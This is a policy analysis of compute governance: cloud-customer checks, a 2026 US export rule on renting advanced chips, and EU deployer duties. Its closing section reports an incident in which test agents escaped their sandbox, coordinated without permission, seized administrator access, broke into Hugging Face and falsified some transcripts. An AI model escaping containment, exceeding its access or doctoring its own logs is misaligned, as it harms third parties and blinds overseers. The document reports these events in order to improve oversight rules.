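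| | Egan and Heim | January 2024 proposed rule | SB 1047 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom the provider checks | Any customer near the compute threshold | Every foreign customer | Any customer using enough compute to train a covered model |
| What it does about large training runs | Checks owners and purpose; reports high-risk customers | Reports runs by foreign customers | Assesses whether the customer intends such a run |
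| Cutting off a customer | If checks are incomplete, or on a regulator's order | If Commerce prohibits dealings over malicious cyber activity | Provider must have the ability; no stated trigger |
| What became of it | Partly adopted in Order 14110, for foreign customers only | Not final when Order 14110 was revoked | Vetoed |

A threshold based on a cluster's peak speed, as in SB 1047, can miss large training runs. About 32,000 H100s can complete 10²⁶ operations in 90 days at the speed assumed earlier, but their combined peak is below the threshold, at about 6.4 × 10¹⁹ operations per second even in fast 8-bit arithmetic. Unless the chips belonged to a larger connected cluster, their operator would have had no duties under SB 1047, even if a customer trained a covered model on them. Egan and Heim's threshold avoids this problem because it counts the customer's total use.

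SB 1047 also required providers to be able to shut a customer down, but it didn't specify who could order a shutdown or on what evidence. A provider could have complied by building the capability and never using it. That might be acceptable for a first law, because the capability has to exist before a regulator can order its use. But the companies involved would want to know when to expect a shutdown. A mistaken ten-day suspension would cost the customer in the example $24 million in rent for idle chips and delay its model.

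A drafter should also treat training and inference differently. Developers regularly save copies of a model during training, so an interrupted run can usually resume days later with little lost work. If the provider cuts off a finished model, everyone who relies on it loses the service at once, perhaps including hospitals. According to Heim and colleagues, providers can easily suspend a whole account but can't currently pick out one model inside it without seeing the customer's code or data. An order to withdraw a single model should therefore go to the developer first, and the provider should suspend the account only if that fails.

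### How far the comparison with banks holds

Egan and Heim model their customer checks on banking, and the January 2024 rule also borrowed from it. American banks must identify their customers and the owners of business customers, assess the risk each customer poses, and examine risky ones more closely. They must also monitor accounts and report suspicious activity to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), part of the Treasury. Cash transactions above $10,000 in a day must be reported even if nothing looks suspicious.

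Egan and Heim cite an estimate that financial crime compliance cost $40.7 billion in the United States in 2022 and $274.1 billion worldwide. The estimate comes from LexisNexis Risk Solutions, which sells compliance services and benefits if the problem looks big. The US Government Accountability Office looked at eleven banks in 2020 and found more modest costs: about 2% of operating expenses at each of the three smallest and less than 1% at each of the three largest. A similar duty on cloud providers would therefore probably weigh most on small providers, unless it applied only to very large customers.

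Banks and other financial firms filed about 4.6 million suspicious-activity reports and 20.8 million reports of large cash transactions in the 2023 fiscal year, according to FinCEN. The 2024 federal budget provided for 350 FinCEN staff, or one for roughly every 13,000 suspicious-activity reports, though other agencies read the reports too. Part of the reason for the volume is that the government can punish a bank for missing a criminal but rarely punishes one for reporting an honest customer, so cautious banks over-report.

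Little is known about how much crime all this prevents. The Accountability Office estimated that more than 72% of staff at six federal law-enforcement agencies used the reports in investigations between 2015 and 2018. But the Bank Policy Institute, which represents large banks and wants lighter rules, surveyed 19 institutions and found that police or prosecutors followed up a median of about 4% of their suspicious-activity reports. The researcher Ronald Pol estimated in 2020 that anti-money-laundering policy affects less than 0.1% of criminal finances worldwide. His figure is based on money that governments recover, so it leaves out criminals whom the checks deter from using banks, and nobody has a good way to count them.

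Compute differs from banking in ways that mostly favour placing a duty on providers. The United States has about 9,000 banks and credit unions with many millions of customers, whereas only a few companies rent out compute on the scale needed for the largest models, and very few developers build those models. If 50 customers a year crossed the threshold and a very thorough check cost $1 million each, the total would be $50 million, roughly an eight-hundredth of the estimated cost to American financial firms. A regulator could read every report and visit every customer. A fake company with no history would also be easier to notice if it tried to buy $432 million of computing time than if it opened a current account.

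A bank that reports suspicious transactions is looking for something illegal, such as the proceeds of drug sales. A large training run is usually lawful, and the provider can't see the features that might make it dangerous. If the law required providers to report "suspicious" training, they would have little idea what to look for, and would probably report nothing or everything. The bank's duty to report large cash transactions is a better model, because it depends on a number the bank already has and a report doesn't imply wrongdoing. Similarly, a cloud provider would automatically report any customer whose total compute use passes a set amount, and the regulator would compare that total with what the developer has declared.

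Banking history also shows that a duty may do very little if it isn't enforced. Egan and Heim recount that regulators did not enforce the reporting rules from 1972 to 1985, and few banks complied. A $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston then led to a sharp rise in reports. Fines also have to keep pace with the revenue at stake. In October 2024, TD Bank agreed to pay about $3 billion after leaving most of its transactions unmonitored for years, even though every large bank had long known the rules.

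Egan and Heim also expected help from a law that would make companies in the United States disclose their owners to FinCEN from January 2024. In March 2025, FinCEN exempted companies formed in the United States. A cloud provider checking a domestic shell company would therefore have to identify its owners without relying on that register.

### Confidentiality and compelled disclosure

Cloud providers sell privacy, and developers guard their methods closely, so both have reason to object to a duty that makes providers report on their customers. Egan and Heim reply that their scheme needs only the customer's identity and the number and type of chip-hours. Providers could still collect this information under confidential computing, which hides the customer's code and data but not its bill. Heim and colleagues add that the customers involved are nearly all companies, while laws such as the EU's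 General Data Protection Regulation mainly protect individuals.

That is a good answer for the code and data, but usage totals can be commercially sensitive too. If Anthropic's use of Google's chips rose suddenly, Google might infer that a new model was coming. Google already has the billing data, so a reporting duty wouldn't reveal much more to it. The risk increases if the law also makes the provider ask what the compute is for. The customer could instead send that answer to the regulator, and the provider would then only need confirmation that the customer had filed it. Bernabei and colleagues similarly suggest that monitoring built into chips should collect only a few critical facts, such as whether training has passed a threshold, and none of the training data.

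In the United States, the Stored Communications Act of 1986 generally forbids companies that sell computer storage or processing to the public from voluntarily giving customer records to the government, with exceptions for consent and emergencies. The government can obtain a customer's name, session times and means of payment with a subpoena, but it would probably need a court order for more detailed records of hardware use, and it generally needs a warrant for the contents of files. A compute statute should therefore expressly require the reports and specify how they fit with the 1986 act. The law already protects banks from customer lawsuits over suspicious-activity reports, and cloud providers would want the same protection.

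The US Constitution appears to allow such a reporting duty. In *California Bankers Association v. Shultz* (1974), the Supreme Court upheld the requirement that banks keep records and report large domestic cash transactions. But in *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), it struck down a city rule that made hotels show their guest registers to the police on demand, because the hotels had no chance to have a neutral decision-maker review the demand first. A routine report at a fixed threshold is closer to the bank case. If the regulator can demand further records, the statute should let the provider challenge the demand before it has to comply.

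A president probably can't create the whole scheme by executive order. Heim and colleagues explain that the emergency powers behind Orders 13984 and 14110 apply to dealings with foreigners. The Defense Production Act lets the government collect information from domestic companies to assess the country's industrial base, but not monitor them continuously. Checks on domestic customers would need a new statute.

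An American company's duty to report on foreign customers may also conflict with the laws of those customers' countries. The European Court of Justice has twice struck down agreements on sending personal data to the United States. Heim and colleagues suggest that a provider could report a customer from an allied country to that country's government, if the two governments share information. This would lower the legal risk, but the American regulator would have to wait for its ally to pass on information about a training run.

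### Customers who leave and developers with their own chips

If only one country imposes checks, customers may rent elsewhere. Egan and Heim accept that acting alone could make American providers less attractive and, over time, weaken the control the scheme depends on. They therefore call for an international body like the Financial Action Task Force, which sets common standards against money laundering. Heim and colleagues call for one too, and discuss making access to advanced chips conditional on adopting the standards. They acknowledge that this could hurt the American chip industry, and that it works only while the United States and its partners lead in making the chips.

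How many customers would leave depends on what the duty requires. Even a $1 million check is about 0.2% of the $432 million contract in the example. A customer that moved would lose far more than that from each week without chips, and it would first have to find 50,000 unreserved ones. An identity check alone is unlikely to drive such a customer abroad, but a duty to reveal its methods or a serious chance of suspension might. The rule can also cover an American provider's foreign data centres, so the customer would have to leave the provider as well as the country.

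Developers with their own chips are a more serious problem. Epoch AI estimates that Google DeepMind, Meta's AI laboratory and SpaceXAI, which mostly use their own or their parent companies' chips, accounted for about 52% of the five leading developers' compute in December 2025. A duty to check customers does nothing when a developer supplies its own compute, and a duty to report usage only makes the developer report on itself twice. Heim and colleagues suggest whistleblower schemes and direct inspections in place of an independent provider's checks.

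An inspector can't rely on the machines' readings alone, because the company under inspection controls the software that reports them. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, tested a method that measures power use directly. They clamped a current probe around the power cables of an Nvidia H200 chip and made 930 five-second recordings of ordinary jobs, covering 17 AI models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. Their classifier used only the power signal to distinguish training, inference and other computing, with 97% accuracy on models absent from its training data. The operator can't forge this signal by editing a log, but the method requires physical access and probably a continuous presence on site, and it was tested on only one chip.

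An inspector could put probes on a random sample of chips rather than on every one. Suppose a company declares that a data centre does only inference, but secretly uses 5% of its chips for training. If the inspector tests 100 chips and the probe makes no mistakes, the chance of missing the training is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%. With 97% accuracy there would be a few false alarms, which the inspector could resolve by testing those chips again. Sampling is much less useful at a site that openly does training, because finding more training there wouldn't show that the company had lied. The inspector would instead have to combine the number of chips and the electricity bill with the company's records of which jobs ran when, and check a sample of those records in detail.

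### Providers that own part of the customer

Microsoft is a shareholder in OpenAI and one of its cloud providers, and Anthropic has close financial ties to its main providers, Amazon and Google. Heim and colleagues warn that a provider and developer with such ties have unusually strong incentives to collude on false reports, since both gain when the developer moves quickly.

If a cloud provider owns a large stake in a developer, even the largest realistic fine may not persuade it to suspend a training run. Suppose the provider owns a quarter of the developer, and suspending the run would reduce the developer's value by $8 billion. The provider would lose $2 billion on its shares, in addition to the lost rent. With the one in ten chance of detection used earlier, the fine would have to exceed $20 billion to make suspension the better choice, and no regulator is likely to impose a fine that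 large.

Heim and colleagues suggest rules to keep providers independent enough of their customers, licences that a dishonest provider could lose, and limits on partnerships between providers and customers, including through competition law. Breaking up the partnerships would remove the conflict of interest, but it would take a long time and affect much more than safety. For a company that earns most of its money from other customers, losing a licence is a bigger threat than a fine, although a government may hesitate to close a cloud that many of its own departments use.

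A simpler approach is to give the provider fewer decisions to make. Its billing system can send the regulator the monthly chip-hours of every customer above the threshold, without a manager deciding whether the figures look suspicious. An outside auditor can compare the figures with the invoices and electricity bills. When a shutdown is necessary, the regulator or a court can order it. A provider with a stake in its customer could still falsify the figures, but it would also have to falsify its accounts, which risks prosecution for fraud and requires many more people to stay silent.

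## The 2026 US rule on renting out advanced chips

Most American proposals for checks on cloud customers stalled, but the government has since imposed a similar duty on data centres abroad. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November 2026, requires a licence when a foreign data centre rents large amounts of advanced computing power to companies from China and other countries under US arms embargoes. It is an export control, so it depends on where the customer is from and how much computing power they rent, and has little to do with how safe their model is. It is still useful to anyone drafting a compute rule, because it divides the work between companies that sell chips and those that rent them out, and gives lenders a reason to find out who the customers are.

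### Companies that could rent what they couldn't buy

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to Chinese companies since 2022, as Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026) recounts. In October 2023 the bureau, part of the Commerce Department, extended the restriction to chips shipped to a third country "for an entity" headquartered in China. According to the National Law Review (2026), this text did not expressly cover a data centre in a country such as Malaysia that kept the chips and sold computing time to a Chinese customer. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand soon appeared regularly in lists of the ten largest importers of AI chips. Some of those chips probably went on to China illegally, but Chinese companies had less need to smuggle chips because they could apparently rent them.

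Renting seemed legal because the bureau had concluded in a January 2009 opinion, reaffirmed in 2014, that the export regulations do not cover the supply of computing capacity, according to Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A cloud provider sends the user only the results of the computation, not chips, software or technology.

The Biden administration took a much broader approach in January 2025. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), known as the AI Diffusion Rule, would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide, except for 18 allies, and capped the total for many other countries. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025) adds that large cloud companies could have got one authorisation for data centres worldwide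 if they kept at least 75% of their advanced chips in the United States and certain allied countries. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it wouldn't enforce the rule, and the November 2026 rule formally repeals it. The new rule depends much more on who uses the chips than the Diffusion Rule did, which mainly limited where they could go.

The bureau took two smaller steps in between. In May 2025 it told suppliers to treat a data centre that trains AI models for Chinese companies as a red flag for weapons or military-intelligence uses, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*. Then the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) set out when the bureau would consider licences for sending some less powerful chips to China itself. Under that policy, the company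 receiving the chips must run rigorous know-your-customer checks so that parties barred by the export rules can't use the chips remotely. Shipments of a product to China and Macau also can't exceed half of what American customers receive. Commerce would struggle to fine a company in China for neglecting the checks, but it can make them a condition of getting the chips.

### From the chip supplier to the customer's customer

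Section 744.24 of the Export Administration Regulations, which the November rule added, places the first duty on the supplier. Anyone who exports or passes on advanced chips, or servers containing them, needs a licence if they know that the data centre receiving them provides, or will provide, more than 12 million aggregate TPP to restricted companies. Total processing performance (TPP) is the export-control measure of a chip's speed, and aggregate TPP is the sum over a group of chips. Suppose a data centre in Norway orders 5,000 H100 chips and plans to rent 900 of them to a Chinese video-game company. Those 900 chips total about 14.2 million TPP, so a supplier that knows of the plan must apply for a licence, and the bureau decides case by case.

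A company is restricted if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in Macau or in one of more than 20 embargoed countries, including China, Russia and Iran. The video-game company therefore couldn't avoid the rule by renting through an Irish subsidiary. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the usual allowance for small amounts of American content doesn't apply, so a server maker couldn't avoid the rule by building American chips into a foreign machine.

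Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) points out that "knowledge" under the regulations includes being aware of a high probability. A supplier that never asked about a data centre's customers might still plead ignorance, so the rule requires the supplier to obtain information about the data centre's own customer checks, including whether anyone in a restricted country directly or indirectly owns or controls a customer. If the data centre can't or won't provide enough information, the rule presumes that the supplier knows of a prohibited use, unless the supplier resolves the doubt before going ahead.

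This presumption is probably the most useful part of the rule for other drafters. Nvidia can't see who rents a chip after delivery, but before delivery it can withhold chips that the data centre badly needs. The presumption gives both sides a reason to exchange the information, because if the data centre refuses to answer, it may lose its chips and the supplier may lose the sale. Without the presumption, a supplier might do best to ask nothing. However, the supplier sees only the data centre's account of its checks, so a data centre that falsifies its records might still get the chips.

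The supplier also has less control over the data centre after delivery. The Norwegian company might start by renting 600 chips to the Chinese customer, about 9.5 million TPP, and a year later raise the number to 900. The supplier needed no licence for the original sale, but it had to warn the buyer that such a change would require one. The data centre must then obtain that licence. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) describes how installed chips can come under the rule when their use changes, even if nobody moves them. The bureau treats the change of use as a transfer within the country.

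WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that this duty applies even to an operator that had no part in importing the chips, with no exception for American companies' foreign data centres. The preamble mentions the owner, the operator and any other party making the transfer. That list leaves out few parties, but it doesn't settle who must apply at a site like Abilene, where one company runs the building and another owns the chips.

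The rule can also cover rentals to a customer that isn't itself restricted. Suppose the Norwegian data centre rents 1,000 chips to a Danish software company. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) quotes the preamble, which treats the data centre as serving a Chinese company if the Danish company trains models for that company, takes part in training them or provides it with models. Taken literally, this could include a chatbot company with a single Chinese business customer, though the bureau might count only the computing power used by that customer's requests.

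Billing records and hardware data do not show whom a model is for, so the operator has to ask. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) suggests that data centres may have to amend their contracts with customers, and that those customers may have to do the same with their own customers. Contractual promises like these cost little, but each company depends on the honesty of the next.

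These duties don't apply to chips inside the United States, because those chips haven't been exported. The National Law Review points out that a Chinese company can rent from an American data centre without triggering the rule. The January 2024 proposal on foreign cloud customers would have covered at least such a customer's identity and any large training run. It is odd that a rule about access to American computing power requires the Norwegian operator to examine a Chinese customer that a Texan operator could accept without the same checks.

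### Shopping recommendations and existing customers

A data centre can provide any amount of computing power to a restricted company without the new licence if the company uses it only for a "commercial recommender system", which ranks or suggests products or content. The exception does not cover systems that generate text, images or software. The supplier must send the bureau details of the arrangement, including the customer, the aggregate TPP and the checks it performed, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

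An online shop that uses 2,000 chips for product suggestions by day and a chatbot by night would therefore need a licence. But the operator might not notice the chatbot, because both jobs are inference and it can't normally see the customer's code, so the exception will rest largely on what the customer says. Katten also found that the preamble contradicts the regulation, which exempts operators serving recommender systems. Under the preamble, these operators may continue for 90 days and then need a licence.

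The 90 days are the transition period for existing services. A data centre that already provided a "significant volume" of computing power to restricted companies must have a licence by 17 February 2027 to continue, and Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer stresses that applying by then isn't enough. Compliance therefore depends partly on how quickly the bureau processes applications. An operator without a licence may "face future export restrictions", but Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) lists as an open question what happens to one that applied in time and got no answer. A drafter can avoid this problem by letting existing services continue while a properly filed application is pending.

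Threatening future restrictions is a sensible way to reach a foreign operator. The Norwegian company may have no property in the United States, but it will probably want the next generation of Nvidia chips. The threat is much weaker against an operator that has all the chips it needs or can buy them from a Chinese manufacturer.

### What 12 million TPP amounts to

A chip's TPP is its peak speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 performs 989.5 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 15,832. It performs twice as many 8-bit operations per second, but each has half as many bits, so the TPP is the same. A threshold in TPP therefore avoids one ambiguity of a threshold in operations per second, which arises because an operator might measure speed at either precision.

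The National Law Review calculates that 758 H100s, or 334 of Nvidia's newer B200 chips, are enough to exceed 12 million TPP. Leading developers use far more, and the campus at Abilene has more than a thousand times that capacity. Renting 758 H100s would cost only about $13 million a year at the hourly rate of $2 per chip assumed earlier. SB 1047's cluster threshold of 10²⁰ operations per second was about 67 times as high as 12 million TPP, measured in 8-bit arithmetic. The Diffusion Rule would have let a buyer receive 26.9 million TPP a year without a licence, which the White House put at roughly 1,700 chips.

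The 12 million TPP limit is on computing speed, while the 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ thresholds in other laws are for total operations. If the chips average 40% of their peak speed, 758 H100s perform about 3 × 10¹⁷ operations per second and would take just over a year to reach 10²⁵ FLOP and more than ten years to reach 10²⁶. The two kinds of limit therefore apply to different customers, as the hypothetical Chinese companies below show. Each rents H100s from one foreign data centre that has no other restricted customers, and those that train models put all their computing into a single one.

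| Customer | Chips and time | Aggregate TPP | Training compute | Over 12 million TPP? | Over 10²⁵ FLOP? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient developer | 700 for two years | 11.1 million | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | No | Yes |
| University group with a short project | 2,000 for one week | 31.7 million | 4.8 × 10²³ | Yes | No |
| Chatbot company running a finished model | 1,000 for one year | 15.8 million | None | Yes | No |
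| Large developer | 50,000 for 180 days | 792 million | 3.1 × 10²⁶ | Yes | Yes |

A limit on chips is easier to enforce. The operator knows from the contract how many chips a customer will get before any are used, and doesn't have to separate training from inference or trust the customer's estimate. A chip limit also suits the purpose of this rule, because the government is worried about Chinese companies running advanced models as well as training them. A domestic safety rule aimed at new and dangerous models has less reason to cover the chatbot company.

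The weakness is that a patient customer can do a lot below the limit. For example, a model the size of DeepSeek's V3 could be trained in about four months on just under 758 chips. The National Law Review's comparison of chips shows that a fixed TPP limit is reached with fewer machines as chips improve, although the total computing power stays the same.

A customer can also split its rentals among several operators. The threshold applies to what a company gets from one data centre or from "linked" data centres, meaning sites whose connections let them work as a single pool. A Chinese company could rent 700 H100s from each of ten unrelated operators and have 111 million TPP in total, with only 11.1 million from each. If it ran one training job across all ten, the sites might become linked. If it ran ten separate experiments, the sites probably wouldn't be linked, and no operator would know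 about the other nine contracts. A regulator that received usage figures from every operator could add them up.

### Whether Commerce can license a service

WilmerHale questions whether the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the statute behind the rule, covers everything the bureau now demands. The act lets Commerce control exports of goods, software and technology, and the bureau used to advise that renting out computing power involved none of these. The bureau had also supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to let it restrict foreign adversaries' use of AI chips through the cloud, but Congress had not passed it by 18 November 2026. This makes it harder for the bureau to argue that it always had that power.

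Commerce can reply that it is still regulating chips. The export regulations already treated a change in how an item is used in a foreign country as a transfer of that item, and the new section requires a licence for one particular change. This argument is strong for the supplier, because selling a chip to a Norwegian data centre is plainly an export. It is weaker for an operator that signs a new customer, because the operator keeps the chip. A court could uphold the supplier's duty and strike down the operator's, which would leave the bureau with some control over new chips but little over those already installed.

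Companies may find it hard to get a court ruling on this in advance. The 2018 act exempts most decisions made under it from the usual judicial review of agency rules, so a court may first consider the question when Commerce penalises someone. A legislature that wants to control the rental of computing power should state in the statute that the service itself needs a licence.

It is unclear how strongly the Bureau of Industry and Security supports its own rule. The bureau announced in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. WilmerHale takes this unusual wording as a sign that agencies disagreed about whether to issue the rule. The bureau must still decide the licence applications.

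### An older ban and some undefined terms

The bureau also claims that some rentals have been illegal since 2023. It now reads the phrase "for an entity" in the older control to cover chips that a restricted company bought indirectly, and data centres where such a company has remote use of more than half of the computing power. Companies that broke this requirement "should submit a voluntary self disclosure", according to the preamble.

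Morrison Foerster calls the bureau's assertions about past deployments "contestable", and the National Law Review mocks the idea that a ban existed for three years without the industry noticing. The bureau's May 2025 guidance also counts against it. The guidance described training for Chinese companies only as a warning sign of military use, which is strange if the bureau already considered many of these rentals illegal. This isn't decisive, because the guidance also covered customers with less than half of a data centre. But a company that discloses its past rentals may be confessing to something a court would have found legal, and Katten recommends speaking to a lawyer first.

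The old and new tests apply to different data centres. A site with 1,000 H100s that rents 600 to a Chinese company provides 9.5 million TPP, which is under the new threshold, but the customer has 60% of the site. A site with 10,000 H100s that rents out 900 is over the new threshold, but the customer has only 9%. The first operator could conclude from the new section that it needs no licence and still be in trouble under the old one.

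Several terms in the new section are also unclear. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer notes that the rule doesn't make clear whether an operator must add up the computing power rented by separate restricted customers. If two unrelated Chinese companies rent 400 H100s each, the total is 12.7 million TPP, but each has only 6.3 million. The rule also doesn't define the "significant volume" that triggers the 90-day deadline, although WilmerHale thinks the bureau probably means 12 million TPP. And an applicant can learn very little from the phrase "case by case" about which customers the bureau will accept.

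The bureau is taking comments until 19 January 2027 and could then change the rule, but companies have to comply in the meantime. The licence deadline for existing services is 29 days after comments close, so operators will probably have to apply before they know whether the bureau will clarify any of this.

### Why lenders check a borrower's customers

The rule doesn't name lenders as duty-holders, and a bank doesn't need a licence just to lend money to a data centre. The outbound investment rules, by contrast, bind investors directly. Katten still advises lenders to add export-control checks to their loan decisions and to have borrowers make promises about who their customers are. It also advises them to treat a breach as an event of default, which usually lets the lender demand early repayment. Its advice extends to companies that bundle data-centre debt into securities for sale to investors.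 It is too early to know how many firms will follow this advice, but they have good financial reasons to.

A data centre repays its loan from rent. At $2 an hour, the Norwegian company's 5,000 H100s earn $87.6 million a year if it rents them all out all the time, and the Chinese customer's 900 chips account for $15.8 million of that. Suppose the loan costs $75 million a year. If the bureau refuses a licence and the customer has to leave, income falls to $71.8 million and the company can't make its payments until it finds another customer. Export restrictions could also prevent it from buying newer chips, and the old ones lose value quickly.

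WilmerHale reads the rule as applying to anyone who possesses the hardware or is responsible for it. A bank that takes the chips as security for a loan, seizes them after a default and keeps renting them to the same Chinese customer might therefore need the licence itself.

Banks already know how to check who owns a company, and here the borrower has to collect the information for its chip supplier anyway. But a lender has no reason to object to a Chinese customer with a licence. Because the lender's interest ends when the loan is repaid, it also has little reason to object to a customer without a licence if it expects that nobody will find out before then.

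A domestic safety rule could involve lenders in the same way without placing any duty on them. If a cloud provider that hid a customer's training run could lose the right to buy new chips, its lenders would want proof that it had filed its reports. A maximum fine of $1 million, as in California's SB 53, would hardly affect a large provider's ability to repay, so its lenders would have little reason to ask for that proof.

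## Duties on deployers

Most organisations that use AI never rent chips, so duties on chip suppliers and data centres affect them only indirectly. A hospital is a deployer when it pays a few cents for an answer from a model that cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train. So is a software firm that runs a downloaded model on rented machines, and so is OpenAI when its staff use a model that nobody outside the company has seen. Deployers differ so much in what they control that some could not comply with a single list of duties.

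### Three kinds of deployer

| | Business using a model through an interface | Firm hosting an open-weight model on rented chips | Developer using its own model internally |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | Hospital that drafts letters with an OpenAI model | Software firm that runs DeepSeek's V3 | OpenAI testing an unreleased model |
| Who controls the model | Developer | The firm | Developer |
| Who sees its behaviour | Hospital sees its users and the results; developer sees requests and replies | The firm; the cloud provider sees only hardware use | Developer |
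| Who can stop it | Hospital, for its own service; developer, for any customer | The firm; the cloud provider, by suspending the account | Developer; its cloud provider, if it has one, by suspending the account |

The hospital's software sends each request to the developer's servers. The hospital can't change the model, but it decides who may use it and what it may do, such as whether it only drafts letters or also sends them. The developer can look for misuse across all its customers. Ansari records that OpenAI keeps logs for 30 days by default to look for abuse, although it can agree to keep less. A cloud platform between the two may also monitor use. Google's platform logs requests and replies for 60 days for certain advanced models, even when another company made them. But neither the developer nor the platform knows the context of a request. The hospital is much more likely to know whether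 a question about lethal doses came from a pharmacist or from someone planning a poisoning.

The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights. Once the software firm has a copy, DeepSeek can't see how the firm uses it or switch it off, and the firm can remove any safeguards. The firm may also use far too little compute for any compute rule to apply. A server with eight Nvidia H200 chips can hold V3, and the server's speed is about 1% of the 12 million TPP limit in the chip-rental rule.

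A developer that uses its own model has more knowledge and control than any other deployer, but it faces the least outside scrutiny. It has no customers to complain about the model, and a cloud provider that rents it the chips can't see what the model is doing.

### What the EU asks of deployers

SpringLex's *Article 26 Obligations of deployers of high-risk AI systems* reproduces the AI Act's definition of a deployer as a person or body "using an AI system under its authority" other than for personal, non-professional purposes. Deployers' main duties are in Article 26, which covers only high-risk systems. Whether a system is high-risk depends mostly on its use, and the Act's list of high-risk uses includes recruitment, credit scoring and access to public benefits.

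According to the European Commission's *Article 26*, a recruitment agency that uses an AI system to rank job applicants, for example, must follow the provider's instructions and give a competent person the authority to oversee the system. If the agency controls the input data, it must make sure they are relevant and representative. It must keep the logs it controls for at least six months and tell applicants that the system helps make decisions about them. If it has reason to think the system is risky even when used as instructed, the agency must stop using it and inform the provider and the authorities. After a serious incident, it must immediately tell the provider, then the authorities.

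These duties apply from 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as machinery, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 26*. The agency would take on the provider's heavier duties if it substantially modified the system or sold it under its own name. Using an open-source system wouldn't exempt it, because the Act's exemption for free and open-source systems doesn't cover high-risk ones, as Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows.

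Article 26 of the EU AI Act doesn't mention compute. That suits its purpose, because even a very small model can wrongly reject thousands of job applicants, and a recruitment agency can compare the model's rankings with the people it interviews. But the article leaves out some powerful systems. A studio that runs a frontier model on 10,000 chips to write game dialogue has no duties under it. A company that lets an AI agent search its own network for security flaws probably has none either, although a mistake could damage other people's systems.

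Deployers may also overlook the duties they have. In IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, a practitioner who helps deployers prepare for the Act reports that many think the vendor is responsible for meeting Article 26. This is one person's experience, but the mistake is easy to make when a deployer's first duty is to follow the vendor's instructions.

### Who deployed the models in July 2026

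In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit security flaws. The agents under test (models that can act, for example by running programs) escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the activity to a model built only for internal research. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the evaluation organisation METR and a researcher from Redwood Research, counts roughly 1,200 agents that communicated without permission, about 700 of which joined the attack.

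OpenAI trained the main model, chose the tests and hosted the environment. No customer had access to that model, so OpenAI was the only possible deployer.

It is less clear whether the law treats a company in this position as a deployer. Ansari cites Pistillo, who finds that the AI Act covers systems a company uses internally, with narrow exceptions. But the Act also excludes research and testing before a system goes on the market or into service, unless the testing takes place in real-world conditions. That phrase probably doesn't cover OpenAI's tests, which reached the real world by accident. California's SB 53 does cover internal use, but loss of control of a model is a reportable incident only if it causes death or injury. The break-in injured nobody, so a duty to report it would have to come from another part of the definition.

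OpenAI had chances to stop the agents well before the break-in. In late May, one internal team noticed agents communicating with each other and reaching the internet. On 26 June, according to OpenAI's technical report, agents gained administrator access to an internal service. The next day, on-call staff investigated an alert and advised that the test run could continue. The agents kept using their access until 4 July, and OpenAI took the service offline on 5 July. The leaders who handled that incident didn't understand the significance of the communication between agents, and the tests resumed on 7 July. The agents broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, four days before OpenAI connected it to its own tests.

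OpenAI therefore controlled the agents and had much of the information it needed, but it had no clear rule about when to act. It has since written rules on who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. For the most severe alerts, it expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. A legislature could require similar rules of every large developer without needing to know how any particular model works.

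The tests also ran without the safeguards that OpenAI gives its customers, because it wanted to measure the models' full abilities. That justifies removing filters that make a model refuse a task, but not leaving out monitoring, which doesn't affect the result. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in, though it made this estimate after it knew what to look for.

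METR's report is good evidence of what the agents did, but it can't settle how well OpenAI responded. METR took no payment but accepted about $400,000 in free computing credits for its experiments. OpenAI chose the period METR could examine, which began on 26 June, and could redact non-public information. It also excluded its own investigation and planned remedies from METR's assignment. The public therefore depends on OpenAI's account of what its staff knew in May. METR has since argued that independent investigators should be able to run the models, read complete transcripts and interview staff, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. A law on internal use should give investigators that access, since no outside party has its own records of what happened.

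Even the developer's records may be unreliable. METR found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. A duty to keep logs, like the one in Article 26, should therefore require the deployer to record an agent's actions somewhere the agent can't change them.

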